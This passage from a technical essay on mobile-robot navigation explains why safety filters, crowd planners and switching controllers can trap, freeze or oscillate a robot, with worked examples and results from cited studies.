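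The goal is at the origin, and the obstacle has a radius of 1.5 and its centre at (0, 3). The Lyapunov function is V = 3x² + ½y², which weights sideways error six times as heavily as error along the approach. In simulation, robots that start near the top of the obstacle come to rest at its highest point, (0, 4.5). A robot that starts at (4, 4), well off to the side, also stops there, because the controller quickly corrects its sideways error and so brings it in line with the obstacle.

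The proof compares curvatures, as in the ellipse example. On the boundary, this robot can rest only where the gradient of V is a positive multiple c of the gradient of h. Such a point is stable if the curvature of V along the boundary exceeds c times that of h. At (0, 4.5), c is 3, the curvature of V is 6 and the curvature of h is 1. Since 6 is greater than 3 × 1, the point is stable and the robot can get stuck there.

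As printed, the theorem requires this inequality in every direction. The paper's example fails it in the direction toward the wall, where the curvature of V is only 1, but the proof uses only directions along the wall, where the example satisfies it. Motion toward or away from the wall always decays because the filter brings the robot to rest against the boundary.

Four years later, Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, extended the analysis to a much wider class of machines. They found that the program can also stop a robot with no obstacle nearby, because the constraint on progress is soft. In one of their examples, the system drifts away from the goal unless the controller pushes back. The program minimizes the combined cost of pushing back and making slow progress, and the robot settles where the two balance,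 at a distance of √(2/p) from the goal. That is 1.4 units when p = 1 and 0.14 when p = 100.

Raising p does not always help. In another example from the same paper, a robot's command sets its acceleration, and combinations of position and speed are limited. When p is below about 0.152, the program's only equilibrium inside the safe region is the goal. But in simulation with p = 0.1, the robot got stuck at two points on the region's boundary. With p = 1 or 10, it stopped in the interior before reaching the goal.

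Tan and Dimarogonas solve this by giving the program a nominal controller that already makes V fall fast enough, and minimising the change to that controller's command instead of the command itself. This removes every unwanted equilibrium in the interior, and the accelerating robot then reached its goal exactly, whatever the value of p. Equilibria can remain on the boundary. With a round obstacle of radius 2 centred at (0, 4) and the goal at the origin, a robot can still stop at (0, 6). They note that no smooth controller could bring the robot to the goal from every starting position in that case, and cite Koditschek and Rimon for the reason.

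The choice of nominal controller can determine whether a robot gets stuck. Mestres and colleagues give an example in which a robot in a round room stops short of its goal even though no obstacle lies between them. Without the wall, the nominal controller would take the robot to the goal along a path that first swings outward. At the point (3, 3), with the goal at (0, 0), this controller commands a velocity of (9, 3), directly into the wall and away from the goal. The filter blocks this motion, and the robot stays at (3, 3) permanently.

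For a velocity-controlled robot and a round obstacle, an engineer can always choose a linear controller that leaves a single saddle point and no trap. But at least one curved obstacle traps a robot with limited steering under every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal, though a nonlinear controller might still escape.

A robot in a real room may have to avoid several walls at once. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) analyzes filters that enforce several barriers together, both with and without a Lyapunov function. When several barriers are active, the stability of a resting point depends only on directions that run along all of them. In three dimensions, two barrier surfaces meet along a curve, and the robot may still slide along it. In one simulation, the robot's path ended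 in a trap at the top of the curve where two overlapping ellipsoids meet.

On a flat floor, two walls that meet in a corner leave no such direction. Any equilibrium in the corner is therefore a trap, however the walls curve. A robot heading straight at its goal has such an equilibrium whenever the two walls together block its way, as when two boxes stand at an angle with the open side facing the robot. The same balance can hold several filtered robots in place, since each is an obstacle to the others.

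With more barriers, it is also possible that no command satisfies all of them. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (Reis and Aguiar, 2024) proves that this can't happen to a robot that moves only when commanded and starts in a safe position, because a command of zero, which keeps the robot still, always satisfies every barrier.

### What do the remedies cost?

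The simplest way to break the balance is to add rotation, which makes the robot veer. In the ellipse example with b = 3, the trap disappears if the nominal command always includes a leftward part equal to 12 percent of its speed toward the goal. One saddle remains, which is the fewest possible. For a wider obstacle with b = 10, the leftward part must be about 132 percent, so the robot heads more than 50 degrees away from its goal even with no obstacles present. The robot also goes left when right would be shorter, and may slide along most of the wall as a result.

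Reis and colleagues proposed a more selective version in 2020. Their controller rotates the Lyapunov function, and a third constraint keeps its slope from lining up with the slope of the barrier when the robot is near the boundary. In simulation, robots that had been stuck on top of the round obstacle all reached the goal. The theorem rules out equilibria on the boundary but does not prove that the robot reaches the goal. It also assumes a convex obstacle and a lopsided Lyapunov function, because rotating one that depends only on distance from the goal changes nothing. Tan and Dimarogonas add that the 2020 paper assumes, without proof, that the enlarged program always has a solution.

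An engineer can reshape the Lyapunov function V, the barrier function h, or both. Reis and Aguiar call a Lyapunov function compatible when it creates no stable equilibrium except the goal, and they give a method for computing one and switching to it smoothly where needed. Their conditions cover two classes of fairly simple machines with quadratic functions, which represent obstacles as ellipses.

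Changing h is easier but uses up floor space. For the ellipse with b = 3, treating the half-width along the approach as 1.61 metres instead of 1 makes the face round enough to remove the trap. The robot then loses 61 centimetres of usable floor in front of the obstacle and as much behind it, which could close off a doorway.

Another approach is to disturb the safety constraint slightly so that the robot starts moving again. Reis and Aguiar warn that this can push the robot out of the safe region if it is stuck on the region's boundary, where robots with safety filters usually get stuck. The robot then loses the safety guarantee that the filter was installed to provide.

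The filter accounts only for the present instant, but a planner that simulates the next few seconds can find a route that first moves away from the goal and later gets closer, provided it looks far enough ahead. In the ellipse example, the trap at (−1, 0) and the tip of the obstacle at (0, 3) are both 5 metres from the goal. To reach the tip, the robot has to follow the wall for 3.3 metres, and it is more than 5 metres from the goal until it gets there.

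A planner that scores each candidate only by its final distance to the goal will therefore stay in the trap unless it simulates more than 3.3 metres of travel. Nav2's default settings cover less than half that distance. To cover it at the same top speed, the planner would have to simulate nearly 7 seconds, which would more than double the computation for every candidate and rely on guesses about where people will be by then.

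A global planner solves the problem of the ellipse by searching a map for a complete route. It sets intermediate goals that lead around the obstacle, each in clear view of the last, so the nominal controller never drives the robot against a wall. The planner needs a map and must search again whenever the surroundings change. If someone leaves a wide box across the planned route, the robot faces the original problem until the planner has updated its map and route.

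Recent work on filters treats this division of labour as necessary. *Exact Signed-Distance Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations* (2026) presents a filter that uses the true outlines of the robot and the obstacles instead of the rounded approximations in simpler filters, so the robot wastes less space when manoeuvring. The paper still calls deadlocks "inevitable" for a method that uses only information about the robot's immediate surroundings, and says that the combination of filter and Lyapunov function should complement a global planner, not replace it. The exact outlines also introduced a new kind of trap, caused by the robot's shape combined with its inability to move sideways. Badly chosen settings can also create such traps.

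The evidence for rotating or reshaping the functions comes from calculation and simulation. Filters have been tested on physical robots, but those tests do not always show whether such changes prevent deadlock. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (2026) reports simulations with up to 30 robots of different kinds and experiments on real robots. Its filter is meant to keep each robot in a state from which it can recover safely, given its capabilities. The paper lists deadlock-aware coordination as future work.

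*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives simple conditions on a filter's settings that ensure good behaviour for linear machines and flat boundaries. Engineers can apply these conditions before building anything. No comparable general rule is available for curved obstacles, cluttered rooms or moving people, so designers usually add a separate routine that detects a stalled robot and tries to free it.

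## Why does a robot among people conclude that no path is safe?

Unlike the obstacles in the last section, people move, so a planner has to estimate where each person will be when the robot arrives and keep the robot away from there. Planners commonly draw a region around each predicted position, large enough to contain the person with a chosen probability, and forbid the robot from entering it. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, coined the term "freezing robot problem" for the stops and needless detours that result when a planner finds no way forward through a crowd.

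### How the gaps close

Suppose that people stand in a row across the robot's path, 3 metres apart. The robot is 0.6 metres wide, and the planner treats each person as a point. Around each point it draws a circle that should contain the person with 95 percent probability, and the radius grows by 0.6 metres for every second of prediction. Neighbouring circles grow into the gap from both sides, so after t seconds the free width in metres is

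3 − 2 × 0.6t = 3 − 1.2t.

Each gap between the circles narrows to 1.8 metres after one second and to 0.6 metres, exactly the robot's width, after two. After that the robot no longer fits through any gap, and at 2.5 seconds the circles touch.

A robot that needs three seconds to reach the row therefore has no permitted way through. Waiting doesn't help, even if the people stand still. Each new camera image shrinks the circles back to the people's present positions, but the robot is still three seconds away, and the circles for three seconds ahead are as large as before.

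If people fill the whole floor in a square grid with the same spacing, the circles for just over three seconds ahead leave the robot nowhere to stand. Yet this crowd has only one person per nine square metres (0.11 per square metre), and most pedestrians would walk through it without slowing down.

The growth rate comes from the prediction model. A simple model assumes that each person keeps walking at the same velocity, apart from random disturbances, and the possible errors add up over time. Trautman (2013) calls the result an "uncertainty explosion" in the doctoral thesis *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* and describes two ways to contain it. Some engineers built more accurate models of individual walkers. Others held the predicted uncertainty at a low fixed level, reasoning that the robot would see the people again and replan before it reached them. Either method can work in the example.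 If the circles grow by only 0.2 metres a second, the gaps stay open for six seconds.

### Why perfect prediction can still fail

Suppose people walk toward the robot shoulder to shoulder, 50 centimetres apart, and the planner knows their paths perfectly. The circles of uncertainty shrink to points, but the gaps between people are still narrower than the robot. It has to go around the whole group, even if everyone in it would let the robot through.

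Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory*, a 2020 conference poster, reproduce the general form of this argument from the 2010 paper. Let J be the cost of a path f, and let z be everything that the robot will observe until the end of the trip. Then

expected cost of the best plan ≥ E[ min J(f | z) ],

where the minimum is over all paths and E is the average over possible futures. The right-hand side is the cost for a planner that sees the future before choosing. No planner with less information can do better on average. In a dense crowd even this lower bound is high, because every path either comes too close to someone or makes a long detour. A better predictor brings the robot closer to the bound but can't take it below.

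The bound assumes that people's paths stay the same whatever the robot does, but real pedestrians make room. The poster shows a recorded group before and after its members notice someone walking the other way. Once they notice, their paths spread apart to leave a channel. A forecast based on each person's own past motion cannot include that channel, because it doesn't exist when the forecast is made.

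Trautman and Krause concluded that individual prediction and its uncertainty "have little to do with the frozen robot problem". Their argument holds in dense crowds, but the conclusion is too strong for sparse ones, where growing circles of uncertainty alone can stop a robot. Trautman's thesis accepts that keeping the circles small is enough to prevent freezing there.

### Predicting the robot and the people together

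A robot can account for people's reactions by predicting how everyone would respond to each path it might take, then choosing the best path. Trautman and Krause rejected a version of this in which everyone gives way to the robot, because it treats the crowd as something the robot controls. They expected such a robot to be obnoxious and possibly dangerous. Their alternative treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths at once.

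The method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves. From the points that a person has already walked through and a likely destination, it gives the plausible continuations of the path and how widely they spread. The joint prediction multiplies these separate distributions, including one for the robot, by an interaction term:

p(all paths) ∝ ψ × p(robot's path) × p(first person's path) × p(second person's path) × …

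For every pair and every future time step, ψ contains a factor

1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²),

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the effect. With α = 0.99 and h = 0.5, a pair 10 centimetres apart contributes a factor of 0.19, a pair 1 metre apart 0.87, and a pair 2 metres apart 0.98. A future in which the robot and an oncoming person both keep straight on is therefore very improbable, while one in which each moves slightly aside is much more probable.

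The software samples many combinations of paths, weights each one by ψ, and looks for the most probable. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, then the software repeats the calculation with new observations. A later version also gives each person several possible destinations, such as the pizza counter or the drinks machine, with probabilities learned from where people had lingered.

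### The cafeteria trials

*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) reports 488 completed runs, out of about 800 attempted, in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. The robot had to travel 6 metres through the lunchtime crowd. Overhead cameras tracked everyone, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Signs at the doors warned customers about the robot, but nobody told them how to behave. The team built the robot up to the size of a human torso and gave it a sun hat because customers hardly noticed the original low machine when there were more than about 0.3 people per square metre.

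An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress toward avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe. A noncooperative planner, which predicted each person's movement separately, had by far the most unsafe runs.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted for crowd density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prediction | 126 | 63% | 63% |
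| Joint prediction | 89 | 28% | about 42% |
| Joint prediction with several destinations | 108 | 19% | about 32% |

The adjustment matters because the planners faced crowds of different densities. About 46 percent of the noncooperative planner's runs fell in the four densest bands with unsafe runs, compared with 19 percent for the best joint planner. The last column applies each planner's unsafe rate in each band to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds. With this adjustment, the published advantage of more than three to one shrinks to about two to one. That is still large, although some bands contain only two or three runs.

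The freezing problem showed up as unsafe runs in the noncooperative planner. This planner could move in any direction, and when it found no safe path through the crowd, it tended to creep along the walls, where the robot's steering was too imprecise to avoid collisions. A simpler reactive planner drove only straight toward the goal, at the highest speed it classified as safe, up to 0.3 metres a second. It was always safe, but in crowds denser than 0.55 people per square metre it froze in the narrow sense, no longer moving forward and waiting for the crowd to thin out.

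Six people also drove the robot by remote control in 85 runs and did better than every autonomous planner at all densities. The best joint planner took about as long as the human drivers in most crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the autonomous planners regularly failed, and the human drivers found the task extremely hard.

Trautman and Patel later tested a faster version of joint prediction on recorded crowds, replacing one pedestrian at a time with the robot. In 3 percent of the 61 full runs, the joint planner's path was more than 25 percent longer than that of the pedestrian it replaced, compared with 44 percent for the dynamic window approach, a widely used reactive method. The joint planner came within 30 centimetres of someone in 15 percent of runs, compared with 50 percent for the dynamic window approach and 5 percent for the humans. But recorded people cannot react to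 a robot, so only the cafeteria trials test whether people would make room for one. The recorded crowds were also thin, with an average peak density of about 0.2 people per square metre.

### Steering away before the robot freezes

*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes no cooperation from other people in crowds of up to one person per square metre, and tries to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze.

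The software picks out the people whose movement brings them closer to the robot's path, such as someone crossing in front or approaching head-on. It predicts where each of them will be a short time later and draws a potential freezing zone, the smallest convex shape that contains all those positions. If the robot is heading into the zone and would come too close to the nearest person, it turns away by the smallest angle that keeps it out. Sometimes the robot can turn less by aiming at where that person is now and passing behind them, since they will have moved on by the time it arrives.

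The zone includes the gaps between people, so the robot tends to go around a group rather than through it, which requires free floor to the side. In denser crowds, the system switches to a learned collision-avoidance policy.

Sathyamoorthy and colleagues count a robot as frozen when it is stuck or oscillating for more than 10 seconds. They report that Frozone reduced freezing by more than 80 percent compared with earlier methods and raised success rates by up to 50 percent. However, they measured freezing with one simulated pedestrian, who walked toward the robot at 1 metre a second from 3 or 4 metres away and stopped in front of it. When the pedestrian started 3 metres away, all the earlier methods halted and then oscillated for more than 15 seconds, while Frozone had already turned aside. This is good evidence that turning early prevents a standoff with one person, but little evidence of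 how often the robot would freeze in a crowd, though the success rates do come from scenes with up to 15 people.

Frozone's other headline result, a doubling of "pedestrian-friendliness", follows partly from the scoring. A robot scores 10 for passing behind someone and otherwise scores its distance from the nearest person, so the measure strongly rewards passing behind people, which Frozone is designed to do.

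### What if a person does not make room?

A robot that relies on people to yield may meet someone who doesn't. Most people in a cafeteria step aside for a slow robot, but someone who is reading a phone or cannot see well may not. Trautman, Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their planner assumes its predictions of people's behavior are correct, and that this assumption is presumably false.

The design limits the effect of a wrong prediction by committing the robot to only one step at a time. If a person keeps walking straight, the next observations make that path more probable, and the robot has to bend its own path further. When a collision was imminent, the cafeteria robot also stopped driving forward and turned on the spot to look for another way. This works if a robot can stop in the space that remains. The cafeteria robot could stop from its top speed in half a second, within about 15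 centimetres. A faster or heavier machine would have to recognise much earlier that a person won't give way.

Joint prediction also allows for some people adjusting their paths more than others. In the most probable combination, a person whose possible paths spread widely adjusts more than one whose path is nearly certain. Trautman and Patel call this spread "flexibility" and note that misjudging it makes a robot either too aggressive or too cautious. But a wide spread can also mean that the robot has little information about someone. The planner might then treat a person who has just come round a corner as flexible, when it has no evidence either way.

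The best reply is that expecting no cooperation can also be unsafe. In the cafeteria, the planner that expected none had more unsafe runs than the planners that expected some, even after the adjustment for density. Frozone doesn't assume cooperation in moderate crowds, but Sathyamoorthy and colleagues concede that they cannot eliminate freezing without it. A robot that expects cooperation can still endanger a person who doesn't move. The best joint planner had 21 unsafe runs, with an operator close by to stop the robot.

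### Measuring how wrong the predictions are

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 keeps the forbidden regions but uses conformal prediction to set their size from measured errors. Engineers collect past predictions, measure how far each missed, and sort the errors. With 99 errors, they draw a circle around the next predicted position, with a radius equal to the 95th smallest error. The circle will contain the person's actual position with at least 95 percent probability, whatever the prediction model, as long as the new error comes from the same kind of situation as the old ones.

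A robot can break that condition just by moving, because people react to it. To account for this, the robot in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes a plan, simulates how people would respond, recalculates the circles from the simulated errors, and plans again. In simulations with ten people, their true paths stayed inside the circles 93 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for circles calibrated without a robot present. The trip took about 11 seconds either way, and success rates were 98 and 99 percent. The circles became more accurate, but there was no sign of fewer collisions.

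Covering more of the possible errors can take longer. When the planners replanned at every step, one that adjusted its circles cautiously during the trip reached 96 percent coverage but took 13 seconds on average, and its times varied far more. Huang and colleagues also found that large circles sometimes left no feasible plan. Their robot then follows its last workable plan, but the safety guarantee no longer holds if this continues for more than 1.25 seconds.

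The guarantee itself is weak for a whole crowd. They prove that the robot avoids everyone throughout the forecast with probability at least

1 − α × N × T,

where α is the error rate allowed for each circle, N is the number of people and T is the number of time steps. With their settings of α = 0.05 and T = 5, ten people give 1 − 2.5, which is below zero and guarantees nothing. To guarantee 95 percent, α would have to be 0.001, and each circle would have to contain all but one in a thousand errors. Circles that large are likely to bring back the freezing problem.

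Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, simulated eight people walking toward a robot in an area of 10 by 10 metres, which is even sparser than the grid in the worked example. An earlier planner that treats oversized regions as hard constraints averaged 102 seconds and never reached the goal within the time limit in ten trials. When people's behaviour changed, its calibration sometimes set the uncertainty to infinity, which forbids the entire floor. Their own planner, CoCoNav, succeeded in nine trials out of ten, without a collision, and averaged 39 seconds.

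CoCoNav treats the regions as soft constraints while searching for a path, so the planner always produces a candidate. A separate check then tests the candidate against the full calibrated regions. If it fails, the software checks a small set of alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking while turning. If none of them passes, the robot brakes anyway and the software records that no certified action was available. In a comparison with eight people moving in all directions, near-hard constraints gave an average trip of 47 seconds and a closest approach of 65 centimetres. Soft constraints alone gave 27 seconds and 52 centimetres. Adding the check raised both figures only slightly, to 29 seconds and 56 centimetres.

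The shape of the regions also matters. People's speed is often harder to predict than their direction, or the reverse, so a circle large enough to cover the largest errors wastes space where errors are smaller. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest recent errors. In the row of people 3 metres apart, ellipses that grew by only 0.3 metres a second along the row would keep the gaps open for four seconds instead of two. The gaps would close sooner if the ellipses' long axes lay along the row.

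They trained a policy with these ellipses and tested it in simulation with 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre area. In one test, a stream of people crossed the robot's route faster than anyone had walked in training. Each run had a limit of 50 seconds.

| Method | Collisions | Timeouts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social force, a relative of potential fields | 16.8% | 81.4% | 1.8% |
| ORCA, which assumes that everyone shares the avoiding | 29.8% | 53.9% | 16.2% |
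| CrowdNav++, a learned policy | 39.4% | 0.0% | 60.6% |
| GenSafeNav, a learned policy with calibrated circles | 26.8% | 2.6% | 70.6% |
| The policy of Li and colleagues, with ellipses | 21.4% | 1.0% | 77.7% |

A timeout is only a rough measure of freezing, since a robot that is slow or circling also runs out of time. Still, the first and third rows show a trade-off between collisions and timeouts. Social force had the fewest collisions largely because it seldom reached its goal, while CrowdNav++ always either reached its goal in time or hit someone. The ellipses improved on GenSafeNav in both columns, so the trade-off isn't fixed. With training otherwise the same, changing circles to ellipses cut collisions from 25.5 to 21.4 percent.

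The new policy still collided almost ten times as often as it did in familiar crowds, where its collision rate was 2.2 percent. The ellipses were meant to contain 90 percent of people's positions, but in the crossing stream they contained 81 percent one step ahead, and the circles only 77 percent. They fell short partly because the software caps the size of each region, which keeps the regions from covering the floor but removes the 90 percent guarantee.

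Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026), in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*, tested much denser simulated crowds, with up to 21 people in a 3 by 3 metre area. Their learned policy reached the goal in more than 99 percent of runs, and 86 percent of runs in randomly moving crowds were collision-free. ORCA stayed safe but froze much more often, because at high density there may be no permitted velocity left. To discourage freezing, Zhang and colleagues reduce the training penalty for being close to people as more people surround the robot. The robot keeps moving partly because it accepts less distance in a crowd, much as a person does.

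These results depend heavily on how the simulated people behave. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, where the people also followed ORCA, an ORCA robot reached its goal without a collision in 99 of 100 runs. In the simulation by Li and colleagues, an ORCA robot collided in 31 percent of runs even in familiar crowds. Guo's and Li's teams also ran their systems on real robots, but reported no collision or freezing rates for those runs. The 2013 cafeteria trials are still better evidence of how often real people make room for a robot than any of the newer simulations are.

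## Why do some robots dither or circle instead of stopping?

A potential-field robot comes to rest where its forward and backward pushes cancel. Many other robots choose one option at a time, such as one of two rules or the left or right route. These robots always have a command to carry out, so they can keep moving without making progress when their objectives conflict. This oscillation has at least four causes, and a fix for one may not work for another.

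### Switching at the boundary between two rules

Suppose the robot at the doorway follows two rules. If the person is more than 1 metre away, it drives forward at half a metre per second, and if the person is closer, it backs up at the same speed. The controller measures the distance ten times a second, so each decision moves the robot 5 centimetres:

- 1.02 metres: drive forward.
- 0.97 metres: back up.
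- 1.02 metres: drive forward.
- 0.97 metres: back up.

Control engineers call this chattering. A controller running 100 times a second would shorten each movement to 5 millimetres but reverse the motors ten times as often. Delay makes the swings larger. If the wheels respond 0.3 seconds after the measurement, the robot travels another 15 centimetres before each reversal.

The usual fix for rapid switching is hysteresis, a rule that keeps the current choice until an alternative is better by a set margin. Here the robot might back up until it is 1.2 metres away, then drive forward until it is 1 metre away. It would still oscillate, but it would reverse about every 0.4 seconds instead of every 0.1. A third rule, to stand still between 1 and 1.2 metres, would end the movement but leave the robot in deadlock, because the two objectives conflict whatever the margin.

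A robot can also move back and forth between two places with no boundary between them. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes a simulated robot that always steps to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. Cell A has a value of 0.1 and its lowest-valued neighbour, B, has 0.3, so the robot steps from A to B. B's other neighbours both have 0.4, so the robot steps back to A and repeats the cycle forever. Howard suggests adding a small penalty for undoing the last move. With these values, the penalty would have to be more than 0.3.

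An early fictional example is Asimov's *Runaround* (1942). Engineers on Mercury casually order an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool surrounded by corrosive gas. The weak order draws it forward, an unusually strong rule of self-preservation drives it back, and it circles the pool at the distance where the two balance. When the engineers add more gas, the robot just circles farther out. It leaves the circle when one of them walks into deadly sunlight, because the rule against letting a human come to harm outranks the other two. The balance explains the robot's distance from the pool but not its circling, since a simple potential-field robot would stand still there unless something also pushed it sideways.

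### Two routes that take turns being cheapest

A planner that recomputes its route several times a second can alternate between two good routes. Suppose route A passes a box, and sensor noise changes how far away the box appears, so the planner's estimate for A alternates between 10.0 and 10.4 metres. Its estimate for route B is always 10.2. The robot is heavy and needs half a second to turn its wheels toward a new route, but the planner recomputes the route ten times a second, so its choice can change before the wheels have finished turning.

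| Decision | Cost of A | Cost of B | Choice with no margin | Choice with a margin of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.2 | A | A |
| 2 | 10.4 | 10.2 | B | A |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.2 | A | A |
| 4 | 10.4 | 10.2 | B | A |

With no margin, the planner switches routes at every decision and the wheels never finish turning. With a margin of 0.5, the robot switches only if the other route's cost is at least 0.5 lower. B's cost is never more than 0.2 lower, so the robot keeps A and sets off. This doesn't raise its average cost, because A also averages 10.2.

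*teb_local_planner* (IvanV, 2018), a question on a forum for robot programmers, describes this problem in a real robot, a heavy platform whose planner alternated between two apparently safe paths when obstacles were close. The wheels kept "dancing" between the two positions and the robot didn't move. It was physically able to make the trip, since it got out when someone set an extra waypoint by hand. Penalising sharp turns did not help. IvanV suspected that sensor noise was enough to make the planner switch paths.

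Even without sensor noise, a robot can switch between two options that it rates almost equally. Howard lists causes such as rounding errors, the order in which a search program stores equal candidates, and weights that drift with the battery's charge.

Alternating between plans can be dangerous as well as slow. In *Topology-Driven Parallel Trajectory Optimization in Dynamic Environments*, De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2024) warn that frequent switching between ways around an obstacle can cause collisions, even if every choice is the best one at that moment. If a robot heading for a pillar starts to turn left, then right, then left again, the turns cancel out and it keeps heading for the pillar.

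*Revisiting Replanning from Scratch*, a 2025 paper, argues that a planner will avoid this oscillation without any special rule if each new route is close enough to optimal. Movement does help to break a tie. Suppose a lighter robot starts immediately at half a metre per second, and A and B lead in opposite directions. After half a second it is 25 centimetres along A, so even in the worst case A's path cost is 10.15, while B's is 10.45. But if the planner decides again after a tenth of a second, the robot has moved only 5 centimetres. In the worst case, A's path cost is then 10.35 and B's is 10.25, so the robot turns back. The argument works only if the robot moves far enough between decisions to outweigh the noise.

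### Margins, commitment periods and switching penalties

The planner IvanV used, ROS's *teb_local_planner*, has a setting for hysteresis. According to its manual page, a new path replaces the old one only if its cost is less than the old path's cost multiplied by a chosen factor. At a factor of 0.95, B would need a cost below 9.88 to replace A, whose cost is 10.4. The default factor is 1.0, which gives no margin.

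Another setting imposes a commitment period, a minimum time between switches. The planner's author added it after IvanV's report. In the table's example, a period of half a second would let the wheels finish turning. ROS's *Changelog for package teb_local_planner* (2018) says the setting "might reduce oscillations in some scenarios". It is off by default so that an update would not change how existing robots behave. Both settings govern switches between paths that pass obstacles on different sides. The manual still lists jumps caused by noise between paths on the same side as a problem to solve.

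De Groot and colleagues multiply the previous choice's penalty score by 0.75, so their planner switches only to an alternative that scores more than 25 percent lower. They tested it in 200 simulated trips along a corridor with 12 pedestrians. Trips took an average of 13.6 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.0 second, compared with 14.9 and 2.4 seconds for the ROS planner, which they ran mostly on its default settings. Their planner avoided collisions in 93 percent of trips and the ROS planner in 92 percent. Switching less often would explain the more consistent times, but the planners differ in too many other ways to be sure that it did.

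If the margin is too large, the robot sticks with a bad choice. Suppose someone leaves a trolley on route A and its cost rises to 12. With a margin of 0.5, the robot switches to B and lowers its cost by 1.8. With a margin of 2, it stays on A. A factor of 0.75 would keep it there until A's cost passed 13.6. The margin should therefore be only a little larger than the noise, and in this example anything above 0.2 is enough.

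Other planners favor the current path in different ways. *SHINE* (2024), a method for robots moving among people, also gives the current way through a crowd a better score, partly because rapid switching looks indecisive to the people nearby. *FORTE* (2026) keeps the previous path as long as its estimated risk stays below a fixed limit. This avoids needless switching, but the robot can pass up a much safer path because the previous one is still under the limit.

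A commitment period reduces dithering but has a similar drawback. A robot that commits to a route for five seconds at half a metre per second can drive another 2.5 metres after someone blocks the route. The collision check must be able to override the commitment, or the robot may crash.

A switching penalty, which adds a cost to each change of action, can itself stop a robot. Howard describes a planner that adds a penalty for starting to move and so calculates a slightly lower cost for waiting every time. For example, if setting off has a cost of 10.2 plus a penalty of 0.3, the total is 10.5. Waiting one cycle first adds 0.1, but the planner ignores the penalty for setting off later, so it calculates a total of only 10.3. The robot waits, and the same calculation repeats in the next cycle. If the planner included the later penalty, the total for waiting would be 10.6 and the robot would go.

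None of these settings helps when two parts of the software conflict. In another of Howard's examples, a short-range planner allows the robot to cross a slightly risky strip of floor that the route planner avoids. If control passes back and forth between them, the robot starts the detour, turns to cut the corner, and then returns to the detour. Adding a margin to either planner doesn't help, because each is already consistent in its own choices. The designer has to decide which planner takes priority.

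### Two robots that keep stepping aside

Two robots can also make each other oscillate. Suppose each is 80 centimetres wide and drives straight toward the other at half a metre per second, starting with their centres 4 metres apart. They would meet in four seconds, so to pass, they must move apart sideways at about 0.2 metres per second.

A common collision-avoidance method uses velocity obstacles. For robot A, the velocity obstacle of robot B is the set of all velocities at which A would eventually hit B if B kept its present velocity. A picks a velocity outside that set, as close as possible to the one that leads straight to its goal. This works well if B is a passing cart. But if B uses the same method, each robot makes the full correction needed to avoid the other, and given the other's new velocity, each could have gone straight.

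In 2008, van den Berg, Lin and Manocha solved this in *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* by having each robot make half of the correction. The table shows each robot's speed to its own right, in metres per second.

| Decision | Each makes the whole correction | Each makes half |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, on course to collide | 0, on course to collide |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
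| 2 | 0, on course to collide | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

To get this result, the new method rules out a velocity v′ for A whenever

2v′ − v(A) lies in the velocity obstacle of B,

where v(A) is A's current velocity. In other words, it excludes every velocity halfway between A's current velocity and one that would cause a collision. At the second decision, going straight is halfway between A's present 0.1 to the right and 0.1 to the left. Moving left at 0.1 would keep A in front of B, so the method rules out going straight and A holds its course.

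Van den Berg and colleagues proved that two robots using this rule neither collide nor oscillate in this way, provided that:

- each knows the other's position, velocity and shape;
- both follow the rule, and their shares of the correction add up to the whole;
- both pass on the same side, which happens automatically if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one.

The shares don't have to be equal. In a simulation with 12 robots crossing a circle, the old method produced chaotic paths, while the new one produced smooth paths without collisions. But in a dense crowd, the rule may exclude every velocity that a robot can reach. The software then picks the velocity with the lowest penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds.

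The condition about sides often fails too. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues point out in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles* that robots have to favour velocities that lead to their goals over those closest to their current velocities. Two robots may then both step toward the same wall, remain face to face, and both step toward the other wall, which researchers call a "reciprocal dance". This differs from the oscillation in the table, where the robots step toward opposite walls and return too soon.

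Snape and colleagues have a robot make the whole correction if it tries to pass on the wrong side, and half if it chooses the correct side. They report smooth, collision-free movement with small wheeled robots, even with added sensor error and delay. However, a ceiling camera located each robot to within a centimetre, far more accurately than a delivery robot can locate pedestrians.

If one of the two is a person, there is no agreed share of the correction, and an inattentive person may make none. The robot first moves sideways at 0.1 metres per second, which isn't enough. At each later decision it makes half of the remaining correction, so its sideways speed rises to 0.15, then 0.175, then about 0.19. At four decisions a second, it nearly reaches the full 0.2 metres per second after one second. That is soon enough for a person 4 metres away, but may be too late for someone who steps out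 of a doorway directly in front of the robot.

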